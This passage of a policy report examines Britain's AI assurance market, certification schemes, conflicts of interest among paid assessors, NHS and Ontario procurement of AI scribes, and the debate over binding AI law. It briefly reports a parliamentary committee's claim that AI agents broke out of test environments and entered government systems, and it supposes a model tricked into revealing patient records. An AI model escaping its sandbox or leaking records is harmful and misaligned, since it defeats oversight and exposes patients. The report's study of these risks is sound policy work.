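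This check earns the BSI Mark of Trust, the part of the three schemes that a patient is most likely to recognise. The government's focus groups found that people judge technology by shortcuts such as brands, word of mouth and quality marks. A patient who saw the mark could easily think it meant the letters were accurate, when the assessor had looked mainly at how the supplier handles risk. Biometric Update suggests that buyers ask what the assessor examined, against which requirements, and who will recognise the certificate.

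### Four obstacles and three ways to check the checkers

The roadmap of September 2025 names four obstacles to a good market in third-party assurance: quality, skills, access to information and innovation.

Officials put quality first because buyers have no reliable way to judge assessors. Technical standards for AI are still developing, so it is often unclear which standards an assessor should apply to a product. The roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38 percent of AI governance tools may use measures that could themselves cause harm. The lemons problem therefore recurs in the market for assurance, where a hospital that could not judge the quality of a letter tool now has to judge the quality of an assessor.

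Skills are an obstacle because an assessor may need to know machine learning, law, standards and the customer's industry, and assurance firms report that they struggle to find such people. Research with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found that firms train their auditors themselves because outside courses are expensive and have little practical use.

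Assessors also need access to material that companies are reluctant to share. Depending on the job, they may want training data, the model's inner workings, records of updates or only some documents. Companies worry about trade secrets, and some have never kept the records. One technical way to protect trade secrets is a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment where outsiders can test a system without the owner handing it over. UK AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted enclaves for evaluating AI.

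The last obstacle is a lack of innovation. New capabilities need new tests, but assessors and developers have few places to work on them together, and investors have little incentive to pay for the research. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, a summary of the consultancy's study for the government, names "positive externalities" among the reasons the market is smaller than it could be. This public-good argument, also made for state testing, explains why ministers have spent public money on a market they want to be commercial.

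Most of the roadmap's analysis concerns quality, and it weighs three models. None of them would certify AI products, which officials left outside the scope of the work. All three are ways of vouching for the assessors:

- *Professionalisation* certifies or registers individual people who have shown that they have the skills.
- *Process certification* gives a quality mark to a method, such as the procedure a firm uses to audit a system for bias.
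- *Accreditation* has UKAS confirm that a firm is competent, impartial and consistent.

Officials preferred professionalisation for the near term. BCS, the professional body for computing, had already called for a register of AI assurance professionals, and the UK Cyber Security Council offered a model, with a common standard of competence and recognised specialisms. Assurance jobs also vary widely, and a skilled person can adapt to them more easily than a certified procedure can.

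They rejected process certification for now, mainly because there is too little agreement on methods. A certificate could suggest a consensus that does not exist and discourage firms from switching to better methods. Certification can also be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the cost. Accreditation has a similar weakness, because UKAS needs a standard to accredit firms against and few exist. UKAS was piloting accreditation for bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, the one area with a settled standard.

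This order of work makes sense, but a qualified person still needs a valid test. Two registered professionals could competently test the same letter tool on different sets of patient notes and reach opposite conclusions.

### What the market figures assume

The roadmap puts the British AI assurance market at more than 524 companies and about £1.01 billion of gross value added, a measure of what an industry contributes to the economy. Both figures, and the following breakdown, come from DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024). Only 84 of the companies specialise in AI assurance, and they account for about £360 million. Another 182 are diversified firms that sell assurance among other things. The remaining 258, almost half, are AI developers and companies that use AI themselves, and the roadmap notes that third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market.

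The 2024 study projected that the market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at the rate of the previous five years, which works out at about 18 percent a year. The roadmap raised the projection to more than £18.8 billion, which would need growth of about 30 percent a year for eleven years. For comparison, the British market for cyber security assurance, which the government describes as mature, is worth nearly £4 billion.

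The higher figure depends on the large assumption that Britain overcomes the present barriers to widespread adoption of AI. A published parliamentary answer to an MP attaches the same condition and gives the figure as a maximum. But lack of confidence is one of those barriers, and ministers promote assurance as a way to remove it. The projection estimates how much work assessors might have if AI were already widely adopted, so it is not evidence that assessors would bring about that adoption. The industry has also not settled on the figure. The government's announcement of its assurance consortium in June 2026 used £18.8 billion, while Sue Daley of techUK spoke in the same document of six-fold growth in a decade, which is close to the older estimate.

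Present demand is more uneven than either number suggests. The 2024 study found it strongest in industries where checks were already routine, such as financial services and pharmaceuticals. Most customers bought assurance to protect their reputation. Among 1,347 business leaders, 94 percent had heard of performance testing but only 35 percent had heard of red teaming. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026) also found that several factors were holding back both supply and demand. BSI cites a survey in which 67 percent of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an outside organisation validated them. However, BSI sells that validation, and respondents could say yes without committing to buy it.

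### What Britain has delivered

The roadmap promised a consortium to build the profession, and DSIT launched it in June 2026 for an initial term of one year, with BCS as leader. The other founding organisations are UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the Chartered Quality Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI. Two independent experts complete the core group, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*.

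BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists five tasks for the consortium's first year. The consortium will write a skills framework and a voluntary code of ethics, map what information assessors need from their customers, and recommend how the profession should grow and which data standards would fit with those of the EU and the United States. BCS thinks assessors will probably show that they follow the code through a professional register. In late September 2026 the consortium was still working on the code, the skills framework and the information map, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026). A year after the roadmap, there was still no professional body that could help a hospital, for example, find a qualified assessor.

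The Centre for AI Measurement is meant to supply better tests. It has £10.5 million for an estimated four years from April 2026, or about £2.6 million a year, according to DSIT's contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026). DSIT awarded the contract to NPL without a competition, on the ground that no reasonable alternative existed. The extra money that UK AISI received in the October 2026 Budget is more than eleven times the value of the Centre's whole contract.

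The Centre's job is to make assessments repeatable and comparable by defining exactly what a test measures and stating how uncertain the result is, as NPL already does for lengths and weights. This could resolve the disagreement between the two professionals over the letter tool, because they would at least have a common way to choose the notes and report the margin of error. The Centre will also help companies try new methods on real products. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* gave 10 November 2026 as the date of the opening event and listed a business department official for the government's keynote, a further sign that the department is now in charge of AI assurance.

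The £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund has moved more slowly. Its first round of applications was due in spring 2026 under the roadmap, but in September techUK was still asking its members what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications". It is also unclear how much money is left. ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means* describes the Centre as part of the fund, and NPL calls it a "cornerstone" of it. If the Centre's £10.5 million comes out of the £11 million, assurance firms will have little to apply for unless the Centre passes some of its money on.

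Singapore began with testing, whereas Britain began with the profession and hopes that good tests will follow. The AI Verify Foundation, which grew out of the Singapore government's AI Verify testing framework, launched a Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. The pilot pairs assurance firms with organisations that already use generative AI applications, and aims to turn what they learn into common practice for technical testing. This addresses the problem of access to information, because each assessor starts with a partner that has agreed to open up its system. Britain has done something similar only on a small scale. Its Fairness Innovation Challenge, which ended in March 2025, gave four teams a total of just over £500,000 to develop ways of auditing AI for bias in healthcare, recruitment, finance and higher education.

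### Certifying results as well as procedures

Papakonstantinou and colleagues think that existing schemes measure the wrong thing, however well governments support them. They scored ten instruments, including ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's AI Act, NIST's framework and a Swiss label for digital services, by reading the published documents. ISO/IEC 42001 scored "strong" for assurance and for coverage of a system's whole life, but "none" for evidence of real-world impact and "none" for giving the market a usable signal. Only the Swiss Digital Trust Label scored "strong" on the market signal. The scores are the researchers' own judgements, but it is easy to check their central finding that none of the ten requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. The letter tool could therefore pass all of them without saving doctors any time.

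They propose certification in tiers, based on LEED, the American rating system for green buildings, which awards certificates at four levels and does not demand perfection on any one measure. The lowest tier would rest on evidence that careful companies already have, such as test results, monitoring logs and incident records. Higher tiers would require evidence of good results in use, which for the letter tool might mean showing that patients went home with fewer medication errors than before.

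They only partly answer the complaint that nobody can yet measure such benefits. They argue that leading AI laboratories already produce most of the evidence for the lowest tier. That is probably true of those laboratories, but not of a start-up with twelve employees and a letter tool. The upper tiers also need measures of benefit, and they concede that these have not matured.

Advocates of certification reply to those who would prefer laws that certification can work while legislators catch up, and that law should set the minimum regardless. In June 2026, Connecticut's governor signed a law creating a pilot programme for independent organisations that check AI systems against goals set by the state.

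Papakonstantinou and colleagues take most seriously the worry that buyers may not care about certification, because price, speed and brand decide many purchases. They propose building certificates into decisions through procurement rules, insurance prices and investors' checks. They cite SOC 2, a voluntary American standard for auditing how service companies protect customers' data, which became close to compulsory once large companies refused to buy without it. This is a good precedent, but it also weakens the idea of a market that runs by itself, because the certificate became valuable when powerful buyers insisted on it.

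*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) is more practical, setting out a four-step procedure that an outside assessor could follow.

1. Find the people in each role, from the leaders who ordered the system and the developers who built it to its users and the communities it affects.
2. Interview them about every stage, beginning with the decision to build the system at all, and collect the data, code and documents.
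3. Score each stage twice, once for how the team worked and once for what came out of it, on a scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading".
4. Grade the whole system and write a report with recommendations.

The researchers tried the procedure on two real systems, one that labelled business documents at a large private company and one that helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. In each case they found a problem that an accuracy test would have missed. At the company, interviews with four employees revealed that managers had pushed the project through to show that they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it would work. A designer said the team was "building something that no one was asking for", and the tool never went into use. At the housing agency, a staff member who worked with the tool had no way to find out how it affected people who needed homes.

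These trials were small, and they tested only half of the method. The researchers collected no data, performance results or documents, so they could judge how the teams had worked but not what the systems produced. They interviewed nobody from the affected communities. Both trials covered work already done, and six outside experts gave their views after a ten-minute presentation. The trials do show that structured interviews can reveal serious faults. Nobody has yet tested whether two assessors would give the same system the same grade.

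One expert, a lawyer at a large car company, could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance, because its own staff would know the business and the system better. Kim and colleagues accept that the incentives are currently missing. They suggest making assurance cheaper by doing it early, when a team is still deciding whether to build the system. This is commercially awkward because a company usually wants a certificate when it has something to sell.

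### When the client pays

In a commercial market, the company being assessed normally chooses and pays the assessor. An assessor who fails too many clients will lose them to more lenient competitors. Assessors can be lenient without lying, by agreeing to a narrower scope, picking easier test cases or softening the wording of a finding. A supplier who expects BSI to be strict can ask for a quote from SGS or one of the German TÜV companies, which also sell AI assessments.

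Supporters of the market can answer that financial auditors have the same conflict of interest and investors still rely on them. But investors rely on them partly because someone checks the auditors. In 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed even though its auditor had approved its accounts, the US Congress created a board to inspect audit firms. The comparison supports using paid assessors who also answer to someone other than their clients.

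Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose safeguards along these lines. Certifiers would have no conflicts of interest with the AI industry and would be governed in the public interest. They would publish their methods, accept independent oversight and undergo regular reviews of whether different certifiers reach consistent results. The reviews look like the most useful safeguard because they directly address the problem of certifiers competing by being lenient. If three certifiers failed a product and a fourth passed it, the fourth would need to explain its decision.

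Kim and colleagues also want researchers to study whether publishing assurance reports at regular intervals would make companies take the process more seriously. Their grading scale includes a verdict of "inadequate access to perform the evaluation", so an assessor whose client withholds records can report that instead of passing the system on the evidence available. They disclose that part of their funding came from a research centre sponsored by PwC, which sells assurance.

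Britain has these safeguards in part. UKAS examines impartiality as well as competence when it accredits a firm, but at the time of the roadmap its AI work had got only as far as the pilot for ISO/IEC 42001. The consortium's code will cover independence, but signing it will be voluntary. BSI is helping to write the skills framework for a market in which it sells assessments. This overlap is hard to avoid because BSI knows more about the work than most organisations. The Ada Lovelace Institute is involved as a counterweight.

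None of this changes who pays. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance* reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute has argued that policymakers may need to fund or subsidise certification schemes to get companies to use them. A subsidy would help the start-up with the letter tool, but the start-up would still pick its own assessor. The conflict of interest would be much smaller if the hospital hired the assessor, because the assessor would then depend on the hospital for the next job. The hospital would need money for this and a contract requiring the supplier to open its records.

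## The case for public procurement as a lever

A supplier is most likely to promise a hospital access to its records while the hospital is still deciding whether to buy. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) contrasts a government's "power of the pen", meaning laws and regulations, with its "power of the purse", which includes the conditions it attaches to purchases. Parliament could take years to pass a law on AI in hospitals, but a hospital can write a duty to report errors into its next contract, which binds the supplier from the day it signs.

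Britain's public sector also spends roughly £400 billion a year on goods, services and building work, so suppliers have good reason to accept its terms. In some markets it is almost the only buyer. A firm that makes software for English hospital wards, for example, can hardly do without the National Health Service (NHS) as a customer.

Reusing test evidence saves more when more buyers accept it. Suppose a supplier spends £40,000 testing the letter tool on 500 old cases. If twenty hospitals accept the results, the test costs £2,000 per hospital, and a private clinic can read the report too. The saving is smaller in practice, because each hospital has its own records system and one test can't show whether the tool fetches allergies correctly from all of them. But the supplier only has to test once per version how the tool handles difficult notes.

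Medicine offers a precedent for this kind of leverage. In 2005 medical journal editors made advance registration a condition of publishing a clinical trial, and registrations on the main American database tripled within two years, according to *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026). Among large, publicly funded heart trials, the share with positive results fell from 57 percent before registration became compulsory to 8 percent afterwards, though a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. The editors had no legal power over researchers, but they controlled access to publication, which researchers wanted, just as a public buyer controls contracts that vendors want.

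Supporters also argue that people meet the state's AI systems in person, at the doctor's or the benefits office, so careful use there can show them what good practice looks like. This works only if somebody tells them AI is being used. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) reports a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults about AI scribes, which record a consultation and write up the notes. Of the 2,795 who had had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90 percent were not aware of a scribe being used. Many of their doctors may not have used one, but others may have done so without mentioning it. In the same poll, 69 percent said they would be more comfortable if the clinician clearly promised to check the scribe's work, and 81 percent wanted clinicians to tell them about the scribe and ask for consent. A hospital can have clinicians do both when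 it introduces the tool.

### What a buyer can ask for at each stage

In the *specification*, the buyer describes what it wants. For the letter tool, the hospital would state what the tool is for, which errors matter most and how many it will tolerate, perhaps one missed allergy in 1,000 letters. It would also describe its patients. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns that scribes may do worse with some regional accents, people who speak English as a second language and people with speech impairments. The supplier can answer with a statement of intended use and a list of known hazards. A buyer who leaves something out will struggle to add it later, because procurement law generally makes public bodies judge bids on the criteria they announced.

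During *supplier selection*, the buyer scores the bids and can ask for test results on the exact version it will receive, a written safety case, outside security reports, a record of past incidents and the name of the underlying model. The weight it gives each item matters as much as which items it asks for. Ontario approved 20 AI scribes for its doctors in 2024. The province's auditor general later found that the accuracy of the notes had counted for only 4 percent of the total score, while a presence in Ontario had counted for up to 30 percent, according to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find*.

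The province also failed to enforce its own list. Eleven of the 20 suppliers had not submitted the outside reports or security certificate it asked for, and five had not submitted threat or privacy assessments (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026). In *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons to learn* (Healthy Debate, 2026), a group of doctors who use scribes considered the buyer's reliance on suppliers' unverified information a more important finding than the scribes' errors.

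*Acceptance testing* comes before the buyer takes delivery. The hospital would repeat the test on old cases with its own patients' notes, including awkward ones. Even a small test can reveal many errors. Ontario approved all 20 of the AI scribes it tried on two simulated consultations, even though nine invented information about the patient, 12 recorded something wrongly and 17 missed key details, according to *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*.

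Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that the errors arose in testing, not in appointments, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. Nobody has reported harm to a patient. But testing protects patients only if the buyer rejects or repairs systems that fail, and Ontario did not require doctors to confirm that they had checked the notes. Spence recommended building that confirmation into the software (CP24, 2026).

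Contract terms let the buyer keep getting evidence about a product after the sale. In July 2026 NHS England and the medicines and medical devices regulator, the MHRA, told hospital boards that their contracts for AI scribes should give them rights to monitor performance, audit compliance and manage changes to the product, including updates to its AI model (NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026)). A new model makes the results of the hospital's acceptance test out of date, and doctors may not notice the change. A good clause might therefore require 30 days' notice, the supplier's test results for the new version and time for the hospital to run its own test before the switch.

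An incident clause can oblige the supplier to report serious errors within a set time, including errors at other customers, which one hospital would never discover on its own. The lawyers' checklist in Mondaq's *Contract Health Check* adds that the contract should settle what happens if the supplier stops meeting the NHS's criteria.

The buyer uses *monitoring* to check whether the tool still works as it did in the test. NHS England tells hospitals to audit clinical notes regularly and to collect their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. Doctors who are supposed to review every note will miss some errors. One patient told Healthwatch England that a scribe's summary had given them a wrong diagnosis, which they caught only because they worked in healthcare.

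At *exit*, the hospital needs its records in a format that another supplier can use, a handover period and proof that the old supplier has deleted patients' data. It has to secure these terms at the start, because a hospital that cannot practically leave has no credible threat with which to enforce its other terms. *Bringing AI-Powered Voice Technology to NHS Frontline Care* (Robinson, 2026) reports that NHS England's Midlands region chose Heidi as its only scribe supplier in July 2026. A region can demand more than a single hospital, but it will find it harder to leave once all its hospitals rely on the same product.

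### Which rules bind the buyer

How much of this a public body must do varies a great deal between countries.

| Instrument | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Britain: *AI Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) | Advice | How officials should choose, buy and use AI |
| Britain: Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Duty on central departments, under government policy | Public records of tools that influence decisions about people or deal with them directly |
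| Britain: AI Management Essentials (2024 draft) | Proposal | A supplier's own rating of how it manages AI |
| European Union: model contract clauses (2025) | Optional, but binding on both sides once signed | Risk management, data, logs, human oversight, accuracy and audits |
| United States: budget office memoranda M-25-21 and M-25-22 (2025) | Duty on federal agencies | Testing and monitoring of high-impact AI, and terms for buying it |
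| Japan: Digital Agency guideline on generative AI (2025) | Rules for ministries | A chief AI officer in each ministry, risk ratings, and checklists for purchases and contracts |
| Singapore: government technology manual (IM8) and Responsible AI Playbook | The manual binds agencies and the playbook advises them | Security and data rules, with guidance on testing and safeguards |

The British transparency duty applies to departments, but it also affects suppliers. A department has to describe the tool's purpose, data, risks and human checks, and it often can't do so without information from the supplier. A sensible department would therefore require that information in the contract. Other public bodies, such as local councils, can publish records voluntarily.

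DSIT proposed to go further with AI Management Essentials, a self-assessment questionnaire it put out for consultation in November 2024. Companies would answer questions about their internal processes, risk management and communication with users. The questionnaire was aimed mainly at smaller firms and drew on ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's framework and the EU's AI Act. DSIT said it hoped to build the tool into government procurement. This could spread basic habits cheaply, especially among start-ups that have never made anyone responsible for AI. But suppliers would be assessing themselves, and their answers, like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, would describe the company rather than its product.

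Procurement specialists wrote the EU's clauses with the Commission's support. The full version, for high-risk systems, turns the AI Act's requirements into promises that a supplier makes to its customer. A lighter version covers other systems. A small council without a specialist lawyer can attach the clauses to an ordinary contract, but the contract must still cover price, intellectual property and liability.

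In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget ordered federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it, train staff and give people a way to appeal. Agencies must stop using systems that fall short unless a senior official grants a waiver. A companion memorandum on purchasing requires them to bar suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent, and to avoid dependence on one supplier. These orders bind agencies, so they affect companies only through the contracts they sign.

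### An AI scribe for an English hospital

Suppose the hospital with the letter tool now wants an AI scribe. It can start with a national registry, which listed 19 suppliers when it opened in January 2026 (NHS England, *NHS backs AI notetaking*, 2026) and 30 by October (NHS England, *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry*).

To join, a supplier must show that it meets the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC), the NHS's common checks on software. It also sends evidence of benefit in the type of NHS service it wants to sell to, a video of the product working as claimed, a document on performance and monitoring, and a price list. According to the official notice, NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry*, suppliers "self-declare compliance" and NHS procurement staff carry out "preliminary completion checks". The staff therefore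 check that the file is complete but do not test whether the scribe is accurate. NHS England endorses none of the suppliers and leaves the decision to the hospital.

| Evidence | Who produces it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| DTAC evidence on safety, data protection, security, compatibility and usability | Supplier | The hospital's specialists |
| Safety case for the product (standard DCB0129) | Supplier | The hospital's clinical safety officer |
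| Safety case for its use in the hospital (DCB0160) | Hospital | The hospital |
| Benefit in the NHS | Supplier, for example in case studies | The hospital |
| Medical device status | Supplier, based on the product's intended purpose | The hospital, plus an approved body for devices in class IIa or above |
| Accuracy in daily use | Supplier and hospital | The hospital |

The hospital appears in every row of the last column. NHS England does not endorse any outside certificate for DTAC, although it is exploring a certification scheme (NHS England's *Conduct a DTAC assessment*). In February 2026 it cut the number of questions on the form by a quarter (NHS England's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC) guidance for buyers and suppliers*). A hospital can pilot a scribe for up to four months, but the supplier has to meet the same requirements during the pilot.

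Until the rules on medical devices changed on 29 July 2026, a supplier had to register its scribe as a class I device, the lowest-risk class, to join the registry. Under MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a scribe is not a medical device if its maker intends it only to transcribe or summarise a conversation, or to suggest codes for conditions the speakers named, and a clinician reviews the result. The same goes for a tool that drafts discharge letters from the patient's record, like the one the hospital already has. A scribe that suggests diagnoses, or that orders tests by itself, is a device. A plain note-taker is also a device if its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".

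In its guidance, NHS England now asks for registration with the MHRA only "as applicable", but its registry notice, republished the same day, still required suppliers to have class I status. The hospital should follow the guidance because it matches the regulator's position.

Doctors have objected to the change. The Royal College of Physicians argues in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* that choosing what goes into a summary already involves judging what matters, and that responsibility for a scribe's mistakes will now fall more heavily on clinicians and hospitals. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports complaints that doctors must assess these products without being trained to do so. Australia's regulator reviewed 12 popular scribes and judged that eight had functions likely to make them medical devices (Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle*).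 An English hospital should therefore check every function of the product it is offered, however the supplier describes it.

The change removed less independent checking than it may seem, because makers of class I devices generally declare their own compliance, and outside certification starts at class IIa. The larger loss is a set of continuing legal duties, such as monitoring the product after sale and reporting serious incidents to the MHRA. The example's best argument for procurement is that a hospital can restore much of this by contract, without waiting for Parliament or the regulator.

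However, each hospital has to review the supplier's file separately. If fifty hospitals consider the same AI scribe, fifty teams may read the same file without any of them testing the product. The registry lets buyers share a supplier's documents, but they would save much more by sharing independent test results. Health Innovation West Midlands' *Ambient Voice Technology (AVT)*, updated in November 2026, describes the technology's effects on cost and safety as "still not well understood".

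The rules may soon change again. In September 2026 the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare made 44 recommendations, all of which have since been officially accepted, according to Mills & Reeve's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). The commission wants regulators to look separately at each medical function of a product such as a scribe, and calls for clear liability and better procurement practice (techUK's *Safe, Fast and Trusted*).

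### Buying for safety and buying British

Governments also use contracts to help domestic firms, which is a separate aim. The two aims can compete for points on the same scorecard, as they did in Ontario. The American budget office's purchasing memorandum also combines them, with an instruction to agencies to favour AI made in the United States.

Britain's £100 million Sovereign AI R&D Procurement Scheme for start-ups also exists mainly to help domestic firms. Its contracts fund the development and piloting of products before wider use, and range from £250,000 to £10 million, with most around £1 million to £3 million, according to Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups*. Three of the first four competitions are for NHS productivity, cheaper computing, and the use of AI across defence systems. Only the fourth, with the National Cyber Security Centre, is for safety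 as such, in the form of technology that tests the security and resilience of AI agents. Winners keep their intellectual property and gain the state as an early customer, according to HM Treasury.

The scheme could still make products safer. A department that pays for a working demonstration in a real clinic can find faults while the product is small and easy to change. Independent technical experts also help assess the applications. But Sovereign AI tells start-ups that a winner can take "the credibility it has earned" into other markets, and a later buyer could mistake that credibility for evidence of reliability. If departments published the results of each trial, including the failures, the next hospital could judge the product on its performance.

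### Where nobody else requires a check

Procurement could matter most in countries with few assessors and no AI regulator. Galdon Clavell and Magaard, who work with the AI auditing group Eticas, found fewer than twenty independent audits and assessments of deployed systems published in a decade across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. Researchers have recorded 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone.

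They blame a lack of money more than a lack of skill. Auditors learn their trade where somebody pays for audits, and nobody in these regions has to pay. They therefore ask anyone who funds an AI system to:

- require an independent evaluation and pay for it from the deployment budget
- judge the system by its effects on people, with local communities and experts involved
- include AI risk in the existing vetting of suppliers and in later reviews
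- secure publication by contract before anyone knows the results
- pay for open testing tools that do not depend on one supplier.

They write mainly for development banks and foundations, but argue that the same conditions would work in a procurement contract or a national budget. They also want local organisations to do the evaluating, because a foreign consultancy hired by a ministry would take the experience with it when it left.

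The publication condition has the best evidence behind it. Eticas audited a Latin American government's system for predicting risks to children, which scored 3.9 million of them using 280 variables, and found that in practice it detected poverty. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but it was never published. Its audit of a Brazilian hospital system was published because the Inter-American Development Bank chose to do so. A publication clause would have taken that choice away from the body with the strongest reason to withhold the findings.

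Eticas would gain work if governments adopted these conditions, and the paper also gives a good reason to doubt procurement in particular. A government that makes up a small share of a foreign supplier's market has little bargaining power, and the supplier's model, data and documents may all be in other countries. Some of the governments also lacked the staff to act on their AI systems' outputs, so they might struggle to act on an audit. Nobody has yet shown that steady demand from public buyers would build a local auditing industry, since every audit Eticas describes was a one-off that a funder chose to pay for. Small states might have a better chance if they bought jointly, or if the development bank financing the purchase required the same terms for all of them.

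## The case for binding rules, and the case against them

Unlike a contract, which binds only companies that want to sell to the buyer, a law can bind every company that sells in the country. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) urged the party to keep that promise.

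Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in November 2024 that he would legislate within a year. The bill would have turned AI companies' voluntary promises to submit models for testing into a legal duty, according to *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025). No bill appeared, and Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, ruled out a "big all-encompassing bill". The King's Speech of May 2026, which listed the government's planned laws, contained no AI bill.

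### Why supporters want a regulator

Supporters of a law think that voluntary checks cannot earn the public's trust, however good the testers are. In *Great public expectations*, Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute argues that the public will have confidence in AI only if it is "safe before sale". Medicines are already regulated this way. Most people who take a pill have never read a trial report, but they know that someone had the power to keep a dangerous drug off the shelves. The Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti also compared AI with medicines when a parliamentary committee questioned regulators in February 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026).

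MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AI will not spread through British business if people don't trust it. They said AI agents have damaged that trust by breaking out of test environments and getting into government systems.

Supporters also worry that companies will cooperate only until cooperation harms their interests. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, gives the fullest account of how this could happen. At present UK AISI offers developers a useful free service by finding faults before customers or criminals do. Testing becomes less attractive to developers as models become more dangerous. If UK AISI warns a company about a new risk and the company releases the model anyway, the warning could help someone sue it for negligence. A cautious company lawyer might then advise against taking the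 test, and the voluntary scheme would "fail when we need it most".

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 only partly fits this prediction, because the White House had reportedly asked American companies to hold new models back from British testers (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express).

Even with full access, UK AISI can only give advice. Ritchie compares it to an excellent fire alarm in a building that still needs sprinklers and fire exits. The Ada Lovelace Institute has objected to this since 2024, when its *Safety first?* called for legal powers to replace voluntary testing. In July 2026 the institute went further and proposed a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when it found harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement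 gap, says top research group* (2026).

The last argument for binding rules is that only developers can fix some faults. Suppose someone can trick the model behind the hospital's letter tool into revealing other patients' records. The hospital can add a filter, but only the developer can train the weakness out of the model. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* points out that British law mostly applies when somebody uses AI, so the responsibility falls on users rather than designers. Ritchie argues that a regulator could demand a fix once from a few developers, instead of thousands of times from firms that can't provide one.

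Supporters of binding rules disagree about what the law should contain. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants one independent body to oversee AI in every sector, prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights, lighter requirements for low-risk systems, and a ban on some uses. Ritchie would regulate only the most powerful models, and would keep the regulator separate from UK AISI so that companies could still talk frankly to its testers. LabourList published a proposal to make UK AISI the regulator instead and have it enforce a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most tasks. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including no legal powers to access models, no compulsory incident reporting and weak protection for whistleblowers.

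### Why opponents would wait

Ministers mainly argue that AI is too varied for a single law. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, then a technology minister, told the House of Lords on 4 June 2026 that regulators already understand their own sectors and their risks (Hansard, 2026). The government had asked 19 regulators to publish plans for enabling safe uses of AI. On this view, people who understand discharge letters should judge the hospital's letter tool, because a general AI regulator would have to learn medicine first.

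Some regulators agree. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, told the February hearing that money was her greatest problem. Computer Weekly reported that the commission's budget has stood at £17.1 million since 2012, which amounts to a 35 percent cut. The data protection regulator did not think AI's challenges to privacy were "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026). This is good evidence that a new law without new money would achieve little. But it doesn't address the complaint about models, because these regulators have no power to approve or refuse an AI product in advance.

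A second objection is that a law would lock in today's immature tests. By spring 2026 Mythos Preview was completing UK AISI's longest hacking tasks every time, so a law that had set those tasks as the safety threshold would already have needed rewriting, and Parliament rewrites laws slowly. Lord Harper, a Conservative, said in the June debate that he would accept a short act requiring existing regulators to follow common principles, but warned against repeating the Online Safety Act, which took years to pass.

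The objection is strong against a law that names particular tests, but much weaker against one that requires companies to hand over their models and report incidents, because testers could then change the tests every month. Several of the committee's ten gaps concern requirements of this second kind.

Lord Young of Acton, another Conservative, argued in the same debate that red tape would favour "well-resourced incumbents who can afford compliance departments" and penalise upstarts. A twelve-person company with a letter tool would find it harder to employ a compliance officer than Google would. But Labour's pledge covered only a handful of very large developers, so the argument applies mainly to the broader bill that the human rights committee wants. Lord Young also took Anthropic's submission of Mythos to UK AISI as proof that companies have a commercial incentive to put safety first, but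 Anthropic withheld the newer version three months later.

The economic case against binding rules is that they could delay AI adoption. Jackson cites a Microsoft report which estimated that a five-year delay in rolling out AI could cost Britain more than £150 billion. Microsoft sells AI, and the figure is for a very long delay and doesn't show that a safety law would cause one.

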